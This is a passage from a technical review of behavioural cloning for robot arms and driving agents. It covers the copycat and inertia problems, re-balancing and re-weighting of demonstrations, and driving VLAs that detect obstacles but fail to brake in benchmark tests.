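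Accumulated error only partly explains why action chunking helps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose a new action at every step, using an observation from several steps earlier, did as well as one that used chunking. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take time to react. Lazzati and colleagues also found that chunking has some of the benefits of averaging several models.

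Both methods make an agent slower to respond to something new. Park and Levine's robots act 50 times a second, so a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second. A car driving at 50 km/h with chunks that long would travel 7 metres before it could react to a pedestrian. These robot experiments measured whether the agent finished its task, so a method that improved their results may still be unsuitable for emergency braking. Lazzati and colleagues mention attempts to limit the delay by mixing long and short chunks or choosing the chunk length during operation.

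### Repeating the last action

Consecutive actions are often identical, unlike consecutive images in a classification dataset, which are usually unrelated. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago. A policy whose input reveals the previous action can therefore predict most recorded actions without using any information about the road.

In the running example, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, and 36 of them, all in one emergency, require hard braking. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action makes two mistakes on the recording, one when the braking starts and one when it stops.

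| Test of the copying policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded steps | 99.994% |
| Recorded braking steps predicted correctly | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| False alarms on recorded steps | 1 in 35,964 |
| Emergency stops when it drives by itself | None |

When the policy drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake. Measuring success separately on braking steps does not detect this failure, although it did detect the earlier agent that never brakes. The test has to let the agent act, or at least examine the moments when the correct action changes.

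de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, so it ignores the pedestrian. Covering the dashboard removes information and makes the policy safer.

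To test this, de Haan and colleagues showed policies their previous action while they learned simple control tasks and Atari games. These policies needed many more demonstrations than policies without the extra information, or failed even with them. In the game Pong, the extra information improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered the score in play. The researchers also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game:

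| Measure | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures vary too widely to be convincing by themselves, but the policy that predicted the recordings less well did better on all three measures of actual driving.

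Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a common form of this problem in simulated towns, which they call the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary at the next step. Policies that received the car's speed as an input learned this pattern, and some stopped and never moved again. The inertia problem caused a larger share of failures as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and the policies trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions.

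They blame the decline on data that grew in size without growing enough in variety. That may not be the whole reason, since Park and Levine found that a larger dataset sometimes slightly reduced a robot's success even when both datasets came from the same source. The increase in cars that failed to move off is more direct evidence of inertia. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image raised success in an unfamiliar town with dense traffic from 13% to 24%, but some cars still got stuck.

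*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition for when training favours copying the previous action over a good driving policy. If each missed change of action adds 1 to the loss, the average loss from copying equals the share of steps at which the action changes. Training favours copying when this share is smaller than the good policy's loss. In the running example, the share is 2 in 36,000, or about 0.006%. A policy that responds to the road but makes a mistake of the same size in one step out of 10,000 has a higher loss. Giving more weight to all 36 braking steps would hardly change the comparison, because copying gets 35 of them right. Wen and colleagues therefore give more weight to the steps at which the action changes.

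Hiding the previous action from a policy may not be enough, because a network can often work out what the agent just did from a series of past observations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focused on policies that see such a series, and named their tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. A policy could use only the latest image, and *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies still do, but one image cannot show whether a pedestrian is walking towards the road or standing still.

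History can also mislead agents in ways other than copying. *MOON* (2026) examines agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building and fail to change course after a wrong turn. Most of the harm from their stored images remained when the researchers replaced those images with copies of the current view or with noise, so the agents cannot have been relying mainly on what the old images showed.

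### Behaviours that take many correct steps

A classifier needs one correct answer for each image, but an emergency stop takes many correct actions in a row. If a behaviour has 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a single error ruins it, the chance of completing it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from any of them. Raising the result to 99% would require about 99.95% accuracy at each step.

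If errors tend to occur together, the chance of success is higher. An agent that fails to see a pedestrian will probably get all 20 steps wrong, and one that sees the pedestrian may get them all right. If every attempt goes one of these two ways, an average accuracy of 99% means the agent succeeds 99% of the time. If the errors never coincide, each of the 20 steps causes failure in a different 1% of attempts, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. This is the lowest success rate that an average accuracy of 99% allows when the steps are those the agent meets before its first error. Success is also 80% if the agent starts braking in only 80% of emergencies but performs the other 19 steps perfectly, which still gives an average accuracy of 99%. Copying produces this pattern because starting to brake is harder than continuing.

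Recovery also changes the result. The table assumes independent errors except in the last row.

| Assumption | Chance of success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Any error is fatal | 82% |
| The agent can recover from one error | 98% |
| It can recover from one error, but accuracy then falls to 90% per step | 90% |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 99% |

The third row shows how accumulated error reduces the benefit of recovery, because a mistake takes the agent into less familiar states. How many errors an agent can safely make depends on the situation. At 50 km/h, braking a tenth of a second late adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance, which matters only if the car would otherwise have stopped with less than that to spare.

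### Turning predictions into actions

A classifier normally outputs the class with the highest score. Agents can choose actions by several different rules, so the same prediction can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a policy gives hard braking at 8 m/s² a probability of 9% and not braking a probability of 91%. An agent that takes the most probable action will not brake, while one that samples from these probabilities has a 9% chance of braking at that step.

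| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely action | Never brakes |
| Random draw at each step | Brakes hard in 9% of steps |
| Average action | Brakes at 0.72 m/s² in every step |
| Median action | Never brakes |
| Lowest expected cost, if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm | Brakes hard |

A policy that outputs a single number learns to predict the average action when training minimises the squared error, which Wen and colleagues describe as the usual loss for such policies. A car braking from 50 km/h at the average, 0.72 m/s², takes 134 metres to stop, compared with 12 metres at 8 m/s². Codevilla and colleagues minimised the absolute error instead, because it corresponded better to driving performance. The median minimises absolute error, and in an example like this it is never an action with a probability below half.

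Drawing actions at random worked for Minecraft agents because placing a table takes one correct action. A car that draws a new action ten times a second has a 61% chance of braking at least once within a second, but each tenth of a second of braking slows it by only about 3 km/h. Unless one braking step makes the next more likely, the car slows no more on average than if it always took the average action. Drawing a whole chunk of actions at once would commit the car to braking for longer.

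A developer cannot assume that an action head that samples actions at random will keep a rare action separate from a common one. Many recent heads work this way and could in principle output either hard braking or no braking, but Lazzati and colleagues found little sign of such distinct alternatives in the robot policies they trained.

The cost-based rule can still brake at a probability of 9%, but it needs accurate probabilities, which a policy that outputs a single number does not provide. Acting in sequence also lets the agent wait for evidence that may be clearer. Waiting a tenth of a second adds little risk when the obstacle is 60 metres away, but at 12 metres and 50 km/h it makes a collision unavoidable. The probability at which the agent should brake therefore falls as it gets closer to the obstacle.

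### The cost of needless braking

Re-balancing raises the prior odds of a rare action, so the agent needs less evidence before taking it. A driving agent will then brake in more emergencies, but also for more shadows and plastic bags.

Suppose a re-balanced agent detects 99% of the steps that call for hard braking and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its accuracy would be 99% on a test set in which half the steps call for hard braking. In ordinary driving, the 1% rate again means about 360 needless braking steps an hour for 36 necessary ones. For half of its braking to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent is better than one that never brakes if missing a necessary braking step is more than ten times as bad as braking needlessly for one step.

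The harm also depends on how the false alarms are spread over time. If they occur separately, the car jolts about once every ten seconds. If they come in runs of 36, the car makes ten full emergency stops an hour, and cars behind may run into it. Requiring three detections in a row before braking would nearly eliminate independent false alarms, since the chance of three together is one in a million. The car would travel about 3 metres further before braking at 50 km/h. But false alarms are often not independent, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one image will probably look like one in the next.

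A needless stop also puts the agent in a new situation. A policy with the inertia problem may then stay stopped in traffic, so one false alarm can lead to a much longer failure.

Rates of missed and needless braking can vary a good deal between training runs, even without re-balancing. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. One braked less reliably and ran into other vehicles more often, while the other often stopped when there was no danger and ran out of time in more episodes. Across twelve training runs, success rates in dense traffic also varied widely, even when the networks started from pretrained image features. A difference between one re-balanced policy and one ordinary policy could therefore be due to a lucky training run rather than re-balancing.

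## Does re-balancing the demonstrations make rare behaviours reliable?

The simplest remedy to carry over from image classification is to show an agent its rare demonstrations more often. Repeating a demonstration requires no new data but adds no information, so it can help only if the agent already had enough examples and training gave them too little weight. Experiments on robots and simulated cars suggest that this is sometimes true.

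### Re-sampling ten robot tasks

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested re-sampling on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household jobs. They built the skewed dataset that Chen and colleagues later used, with 46 demonstrations of the most common task and 5 of the rarest. Their policy, MiniVLA, had already been trained on another set of LIBERO tasks. They used Kang and colleagues' sampling formula, which draws each task in proportion to its number of demonstrations raised to the power q.

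When q is 1, the rarest task gets its natural share, 5/154 or 3.2%. When q is 0.25, its share rises to 7.9%, which is the fourth root of 5 (1.50) divided by the sum of the fourth roots of all ten counts (18.9).

| q | Share of rarest task | Share of most common task | Average success, all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no re-sampling) | 3.2% | 29.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 25.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 18.4% | 25.1% |
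| 0.25 | 7.9% | 13.8% | 27.1% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that more exposure to the rare tasks does not improve performance on them, but their evidence for this is weak because the success rates are averaged over all ten tasks. If the seven rarer tasks had each gained 6 points and the three common ones had each lost 14, the average would have stayed the same. In Kang and colleagues' image tests, square-root sampling more than doubled few-shot accuracy but raised the average only slightly. Retraining the final layer, which Zhu and colleagues did not try, produced larger gains.

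Chance could also hide a modest benefit. Each average comes from 90 attempts at each task, 30 for each of three random seeds. The standard error of the difference between two rows is therefore about 1.7 points, and variation between training runs would add to it.

### Scarcity as well as skew

Zhu and colleagues also trained MiniVLA on a fuller dataset with 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task. Its average success rate was 52%, about twice the 26.5% it reached on the skewed data. But the fuller dataset has 435 demonstrations and the skewed one only 154, so this comparison can't separate the effect of skew from the effect of having less data. The task with the bowl beside the plate had 46 demonstrations in both datasets, yet its success rate was 78.9% with the fuller dataset and 56.7% with the skewed one.

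One possible reason is that demonstrations of other tasks also teach the arm to reach and grasp. Another is that the policy with the fuller dataset may have trained for longer. If both policies made 36 passes through their data, as the identical settings suggest, it made nearly three times as many updates.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, success on the same task rose on the skewed data, although their training logs record the same threefold difference in updates. Their ordinary policy also averaged 40.8% on that data, 14 percentage points more than Zhu and colleagues' policy, which used the same model and demonstrations. That gap is far larger than any difference in the re-sampling table.

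To find where attempts failed, Zhu and colleagues split each one into two phases, reaching the object and everything after. They divided each phase's failure rate after training on the skewed data by its rate after training on the fuller data, then took the geometric mean over the seven rarer tasks. This relative risk was 401% for reaching the object and 164% for the later phase, counting only attempts that got that far. They conclude that scarce data mainly damage the policy's spatial reasoning.

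A ratio can mislead when the two phases start from very different failure rates. With the fuller data, the arm failed to reach the soup tin in only 2 of 90 attempts, so an increase to 29 multiplied the rate by more than 14. When it had to put a wine bottle on a rack, it already failed in 88% of the attempts in which it reached the bottle, so that rate could grow by a factor of at most 1.14. Simple averages of the figures for the seven tasks show that both phases worsened by about 30 percentage points:

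| Average over the seven rarer tasks | Fuller data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to reach the object | 13% | 44% |
| Failed after reaching it | 51% | 81% |
| Completed the task | 43% | 15% |

If the policy trained on skewed data had always reached the object, and its later failure rates had stayed the same, it would have completed these tasks about 19% of the time instead of 15%. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in what happens after it reaches the object.

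### Making new demonstrations from old ones

Zhu and colleagues propose approaching-phase augmentation, which gives the rare tasks new examples of reaching. A program takes a demonstration of a common task and keeps only the part where the arm approaches the object, using signals such as the gripper closing to find where that part ends. It then replaces the object with one from a rare task. In simulation, it renders the scene again with the new object. For a real robot, Zhu and colleagues propose detecting the original object in the camera images and painting the new one in its place.

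The policy trains on these clips with an instruction such as "approach the wine bottle". It also trains on the original demonstrations, with their instructions rewritten to begin the same way.

| Change to the skewed dataset | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5% |
| Rewritten instructions only | 26.0% |
| New clips only | 26.9% |
| Both, with 3 clips per task | 28.8% |
| Both, with 6 clips per task | 36.1% |
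| Both, with 9 clips per task | 32.0% |

New images helped no more than repetition until the instructions explained what the clips showed. Too many clips may also have hurt performance, perhaps because they show only the start of a task. On a real robot arm, the method raised average success from 39.1% to 54.1% across six tasks, each with 4 to 20 demonstrations and 20 attempts.

Better reaching on the rare tasks cannot account for the whole gain in simulation. If failure rates at later steps stayed the same, perfect reaching on those seven tasks would raise the average for all ten by only about 3 points, but the method raised it by nearly 10. Zhu and colleagues report that common tasks improved too. A better reach might also leave the gripper in a better position for the next step.

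Chen and colleagues tested the same method and found a smaller gain, from 40.8% to 44.8%. On the three rarest tasks, average success fell from 16% to 11%, entirely because of one task, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet.

Their own method needs no new demonstrations. It targets the habit they had observed of defaulting to the common action when visual evidence is missing. During training, a program hides the tenth of the image patches that seem most relevant to both the instruction and the action, and the policy makes a second prediction from what remains. The program subtracts 0.3 times this prediction from the ordinary one and applies an extra loss to the result. For a task with nᵢ demonstrations, the extra loss has the weight

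rᵢ = (n_max − nᵢ) / (n_max − n_min)

where n_max and n_min are the largest and smallest numbers of demonstrations. The weight is 0 for the most common task and 1 for the rarest.

| Task | Demonstrations | Ordinary training | New approach clips | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese into the bowl | 7 | 10.5% | 11.8% | 13.7% |
| Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 6 | 38.1% | 20.9% | 54.3% |
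| Wine bottle onto the rack | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 154 in total | 40.8% | 44.8% | 53.0% |

The overall improvement is substantial, but two of the three rarest tasks still nearly always fail. The results also need independent confirmation, because Chen and colleagues give two different counts of test attempts and label their figures for a second policy "synthetic" without explaining why.

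This method partly resembles logit adjustment, because a prediction from a masked image partly reflects what the policy expects without evidence. But logit adjustment subtracts the effect of class frequency when the model is in use, or adds it during training. Chen and colleagues subtract during training and use the ordinary prediction on the robot. They argue that methods such as logit adjustment and classifier retraining are difficult to apply directly to VLAs, and they test neither.

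One difficulty is deciding which frequencies to correct for. The instruction already specifies the task, so task frequencies are not prior probabilities of anything the policy has to predict. A correction would need action frequencies, perhaps separate ones for each kind of situation.

### When repetition worked

Parekh and colleagues better separated skew from scarcity by keeping the total number of demonstrations constant. In a further test on their picking and opening tasks, they repeated the 9 or 10 demonstrations of the scarce behaviour until every behaviour had an equal share. They compared the policy trained on this data with one trained on balanced data, which had more distinct demonstrations of that behaviour and no repeats.

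Over ten training runs, the two policies did not differ significantly in success on four of the five behaviours. Repetition seems to have made up for much of the loss caused by imbalance, although this does not prove that the policies were equally good. Repetition did clearly worse on the fifth behaviour, the block on the right (t = 8.7), where a switch on the table often gets in the arm's way. Parekh and colleagues think the arm needed more varied demonstrations of that movement, and that repeating the same few led to overfitting.

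The caption of the paper's results chart describes the comparison policy as trained on imbalanced data, but according to both the procedure and the discussion, it was trained on balanced data. If the caption were right, four of the five behaviours would have gained nothing measurable from repetition.

Even on the more favourable reading, these results cover only mild imbalances of two or three to one. In Minecraft, where some important actions were thousands of times rarer than others, Kanervisto and colleagues saw no benefit from re-weighting.

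### Weights that follow the loss

Giving each behaviour equal weight does not account for differences in difficulty. Parekh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to drop one ball into a large bin and throw another at a moving target. If both tasks get equal weight, the robot may learn to drop the ball almost perfectly but still miss the target, because throwing needs more practice and allows less error.

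Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, set the weights automatically. Their method first trains a reference policy on the original data and records its loss Rᵢ on each group of demonstrations i. It then trains a second policy with adjustable weights αᵢ, which add up to 1. The weights change so as to increase

Σ αᵢ (Lᵢ − Rᵢ)

while the policy changes so as to reduce it. Here Lᵢ is the second policy's loss on group i, and the bracket is its excess loss. The weight of a group therefore grows when the second policy is further behind the reference on that group than on others. A final policy then trains with the resulting weights.

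Hejna and colleagues used this method to mix large robot datasets, so their groups were whole datasets, not rare behaviours. *ReMix*, the version published in 2025, reports that the learned weights did over 40% better than uniform weights and over 20% better than weights chosen by people. These results came from datasets used to train RT-X, a family of robot policies. The method brought no gain on the full Bridge dataset, a separate collection of robot demonstrations.

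Training the two preliminary policies takes twice as much compute as training the final one. *ProMix* (2026) reduces this compute by finding weights with a small model and transferring them to larger ones. Its average success was 1.4 points higher than Re-Mix's, a difference within the margin of error.

Parekh and colleagues tried Re-Mix on their imbalanced tasks. With 10 demonstrations for the slider and 20 for the drawer, Re-Mix raised success with the slider even above the level reached with balanced data, but success with the drawer fell significantly. A developer who uses Re-Mix to make a driving agent's emergency behaviour more reliable would therefore need to check whether its ordinary driving gets worse.

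Re-Mix can also favour bad demonstrations. Parekh and colleagues mixed 100 good picking demonstrations with 50 poor ones, and used the same two-to-one ratio for the opening task. After re-weighting, average success fell for all five behaviours, significantly for four of them. In a later test with the same ratio, they published the weights that each method gave to the picking data:

| Method | Weight on good demonstrations | Weight on poor demonstrations |
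|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Re-Mix with every reference loss set to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Re-Mix | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Meta-gradient method | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The reference losses, 0.93 for the good demonstrations and 0.52 for the poor ones, help to explain Re-Mix's choice. If the second policy had a loss of 1.5 on both groups, its excess loss would be 0.57 on the good group and 0.98 on the poor one. Re-Mix would then shift weight towards the poor group, without measuring whether its demonstrations are worth imitating.

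The meta-gradient method, which Parekh and colleagues propose, replaces the reference with an estimate of the lowest loss the policy could reach on each group. To estimate it for group i, the program updates the policy's parameters θ using the current weights, and then adjusts the weights according to how that update affected the loss on group i:

θ_new = θ − β₁ Σ αⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ)

change in αⱼ = β₁β₂ ∇Lᵢ(θ_new) · ∇Lⱼ(θ)

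The constants β₁ and β₂ set the sizes of the two steps, and ∇Lⱼ is the gradient of the loss on group j. The second line leaves out the adjustment that makes the weights add up to 1. The product is positive when an update that helps with group j also helps with group i, so demonstrations of one behaviour can gain weight because they help the policy learn another. For example, demonstrations of lifting a block from the left may help the arm learn to lift one from the middle.

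The estimated lowest losses were 1.51 for the good demonstrations and 1.89 for the poor ones. Because the target for the poor demonstrations is higher, the policy appears less far behind on them, so their weight falls. In the picking task, the meta-gradient method did significantly better than Re-Mix for two of the three block positions. In the opening task, the four methods in the table did not differ significantly.

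The method could still neglect a legitimate rare behaviour that is hard to predict. If drivers swerve round obstacles in many different ways, even the best policy will have a high loss on those steps, and the method may treat them like poor demonstrations. More generally, Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a low imitation loss does not guarantee success at the task. They would prefer to balance behaviours by how well the agent performs them, but measuring that requires a realistic simulator or real-world trials.

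### Weighting the moment of decision

The methods above give every step of a rare demonstration the same extra emphasis. Wen and colleagues instead give more weight to the steps where the expert's action changes, because a policy that copies the previous action fails there. They train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. If its squared error is high, past actions did not predict the new one, and something external probably caused the change. In one version, the steps with the largest errors get a fixed high weight and all others get a weight of 1.

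In the running example, an agent that copies its previous action has a lower average loss (0.006%) than one that watches the road but makes an error at one step in 10,000 (0.01%). Giving the two steps where the action changes a weight of 100 raises the copying agent's loss to about 0.55%. The road-watching agent's loss stays at 0.01% if its errors are spread evenly, so training then favours watching the road.

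Wen and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a benchmark with dense traffic and many pedestrians. The policies learned from 100 hours of recorded driving, and most received several past images as well as the current one. For each method, they trained three policies and ran each one through 100 test drives three times. They also repeated the experiment without giving the policies the car's speed.

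| Training method | Drives completed, speed given | Drives completed, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only, no weights | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Past images, no weights | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Past images, more weight where the action changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Past images, more weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Past images, more weight on steps with high error | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Past images, DAgger with 120,000 expert corrections | 35.2% | 28.3% |

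The method closest to re-weighting in image classification groups similar actions into categories and gives rarer categories more weight. It did worse than using no weights. A likely reason is that most steps of a rare action only continue what the car is already doing, so the extra weight rewards copying the previous action as well as making good decisions.

On recorded driving data that included speed, giving more weight to the steps where the action changed reduced errors at those steps but slightly increased them elsewhere. Total prediction error rose slightly as a result, although the policy drove better. Three simulated walking and running robots also earned more reward with a smoother version of the weights. For one of them, the one-legged Hopper, the average reward rose from 740 to 951.

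These gains did not make the policies reliable. The best policy in the table still completed fewer than half of its drives and had 43 collisions, compared with 60 for DAgger. When the policies received the car's speed, the weights only made the policy with past images perform as well as one with a single image. Wen and colleagues did not measure how often a policy braked when it needed to.

Very large weights made some policies forget ordinary driving so much that they sometimes left their lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that recording errors would gain weight because they look like unpredictable changes of action. Poor demonstrations can gain weight in a similar way under Re-Mix.

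### When an agent needs new variety

Repeating demonstrations is most likely to work when the existing ones already cover the ways a behaviour can vary. In Parekh and colleagues' experiments, nine or ten demonstrations seem to have been enough for a block or drawer within easy reach, but not for a path that a switch often blocked. The number needed therefore depends on how much the situation varies, which equalising the shares does not take into account.

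Thirty-six ordinary passes over Zhu and colleagues' data use each of the five rarest demonstrations 36 times. Re-sampling with q = 0.25 raises this to about 88 for the same amount of training. If the policy has already fitted those demonstrations, it can learn little from more repeats about a bottle in a new position.

A developer can look for the cause of an unreliable rare behaviour by comparing the policy's errors on the rare demonstrations used in training with its errors on similar new ones. Large errors on both suggest that the behaviour had too little weight in training, so increasing that weight may help. If the errors are large only on the new demonstrations, the training demonstrations may be too alike. A policy that copies its previous action can still have small errors on both, so the developer should also check the steps where the action changes and test the agent acting by itself.

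For an emergency stop, variety means different pedestrians, speeds, distances and lighting, as well as near misses in which braking was unnecessary. Software can create some of this variety by editing existing recordings, but only if the recorded action is still correct after the edit. A robot arm can follow much the same path towards a bowl or a bottle, so swapping the object produces a usable demonstration. Adding a pedestrian to a recording of ordinary driving does not, because the recorded driver doesn't brake. The developer would also have to supply the correct braking, for example from a simulator or an expert driver.

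## Is retraining only the action head of an agent enough?

Retraining the action head can only correct what the head does with the features it receives, so a developer needs to find where a failure arises before choosing what to retrain. One way is to change one detail of a scene, such as whether it contains an obstacle, and see how the planned path changes.

### Three reasons a car may fail to brake

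*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. The model receives images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It first writes a short explanation of how to drive, then its action head generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The head uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a path through a series of small corrections.

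A missed stop can have three causes, each with its own test and remedy.

| Possible cause | Test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The features contain no sign of the obstacle | Train a simple classifier on the features | Better features |
| The head cannot produce a safe stop | Push the path towards a stop while the head generates it | A different head |
| The obstacle has too little influence on the path | Add or remove the obstacle and compare the paths | Retrain the head, or its connection to the features |

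For the first test, Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear classifier trained on the model's visual features told them apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 (the chance that it scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one). Yet the planned path entered the space occupied by the obstacle in every tested scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres ahead, and 58.1% of planned paths did so across all distances.

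The scenes with an obstacle at 8 metres make the model look worse than it is. Most of its plans in these scenes are to brake almost to a stop, but a car or truck that close leaves too little room to stop, because the distance is measured to the obstacle's centre. The guidance experiment below showed that a safe stop was possible at 12 metres.

The classifier's success has limits too. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that the features can contain information that the policy doesn't use. Telling an obstacle from an empty road is also easier than picking out one dangerous vehicle among many harmless ones.

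### How speed outweighs the obstacle

Cercola and colleagues tested what controls the plan by removing one input at a time from 120 clips of real driving. Removing the record of the car's motion changed the planned progress along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about 12 in another 120 clips, which showed road works, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual behaviour by other vehicles. Swapping the written explanation for another had the smallest effect.

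This is consistent with the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action, but a good driver's plan would also change greatly without speed information, because the distance a car covers in 6.4 seconds on an open road depends mainly on its speed. The paired scenes are better evidence because the right response in them depends on the obstacle.

In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of written explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so the test does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Most plans at 8 metres were also already close to a full stop, so they had little room to become shorter.

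A car that makes an unsafe plan may still avoid a crash by planning again as it gets closer. Cercola and colleagues tested this in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, by placing a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. The share of drives with a front collision rose from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to avoid hitting the vehicle.

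A stricter test made a vehicle already in the recording stop. In 24 scenes, the model's car had to brake to avoid it. The car drove about 2 m/s slower than in the same drive with the other vehicle still moving, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

An older model, Senna, failed in a similar way. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not a stopped vehicle was present, even though it often mentioned that vehicle in its output. The cause may differ, since the two models have different designs and training data.

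### Guiding the head without retraining it

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether Alpamayo's head could produce a safe stop at all. They left its weights alone and added a push to each of the small corrections that form the path:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the partly formed path after k corrections, v is the correction the head would make by itself, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the path runs further past a safe stopping point, and ηₖ sets the strength of the push. The stopping point depends on the obstacle's position, which the researchers first took directly from the simulator.

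| Source of the obstacle's position | Intrusion, original sites | Intrusion, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Simulator | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Estimate from the model's own features | 16.3% | 11.7% |

At the original sites, all the remaining intrusions with exact positions occurred at 8 metres. Guidance also prevented all 13 collisions in the 24 AlpaSim scenes that required braking. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 24 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 12%. The researchers kept the guidance on throughout, so these drives do not show how often it would stop a car needlessly.

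Cercola and colleagues conclude that the head can express safe braking. That is true of its output, but the penalty acts directly on the path, and a strong enough penalty could make almost any generator stop. The experiment shows that the head's own corrections do not prevent a stop. It is harder to tell whether the head has learned how to brake and merely lacks the prompt to do so.

The last row of the table matters most for practice, because a car on the road cannot get obstacle positions from a simulator. A small network used the frozen features to estimate whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. Its guidance did not reduce the distance driven on empty roads at the new sites, but the researchers had only 12 such scenes. The approach also did not transfer from CARLA to AlpaSim, whose images look different.

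### Six driving models with an object in their path

Theodoridis and colleagues studied a wider range of models with their benchmark, ReactBench-AD. A program inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes. It places the object on the path the human driver took, at a point that a car following that path would reach in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The program adds the object and its shadow to every camera view and earlier frame where they should appear, and changes nothing else.

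Each model plans once for the original scene and once for the edited one. The researchers score both plans with the object present. A plan is safe if it causes no collision and, where a map is available, stays on the road. The safety gain is the percentage of safe plans when the model's input includes the object, minus the percentage when it does not. A model that plans the same way with or without the object has a gain of zero.

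The table shows the gains with two seconds' warning. The results for four models come from NAVSIM, a driving dataset with 3,228 suitable scenes. The results for the two Alpamayo models come from 1,045 scenes in an NVIDIA dataset closer to their training data.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
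| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |

Even in the best case, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Braking at up to 8 m/s² could have prevented every collision with the inserted object when the warning was one second or longer, so physical limits do not explain this result. The objects were not hard to see either, since an ordinary object detector found 99.3% of them in the front-camera images.

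The Alpamayo models' written explanations help locate the failure. With a pedestrian ahead, the explanation nearly always changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing or stopping, but the planned path usually did not slow enough. When the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with an order to stop immediately, the share of plans without a collision rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, but most plans still collided. Cercola and colleagues likewise found that the obstacle was recognised more reliably than it was avoided.

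### Teaching one model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues then tried to correct the failure in ReCogDrive by training only its action head. The ordinary recordings could not supply the right actions, because the human drivers had no pedestrian to brake for. The researchers therefore kept each driver's route but calculated a new speed along it. If the car starts at speed v₀ and has a distance Δs left before a point one metre short of the object, it brakes at

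a = min(v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s²)

For example, a car travelling at 30 km/h with 8 metres left would brake at 4.3 m/s². If braking at the maximum of 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision, the target still showed the car braking that hard.

The researchers edited 1,957 scenes to make the hazardous and benign examples. Each pass through the training data had three equal parts:

- 11,742 hazardous examples, with an object in the path and the calculated braking as the target
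- 11,742 benign examples, with the same object beside the path and the driver's own route and speed as the target
- 11,742 ordinary examples, with nothing inserted, drawn afresh from the original recordings for each pass

The benign examples stop the model from learning to brake whenever an image looks edited. The researchers started from the version of ReCogDrive trained by imitation, before its reinforcement learning. They froze the vision-language part and trained the whole action head for three passes over the data, or 276 steps, without tuning the settings.

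| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, pedestrians and cars | +0.5 | +41.4 |
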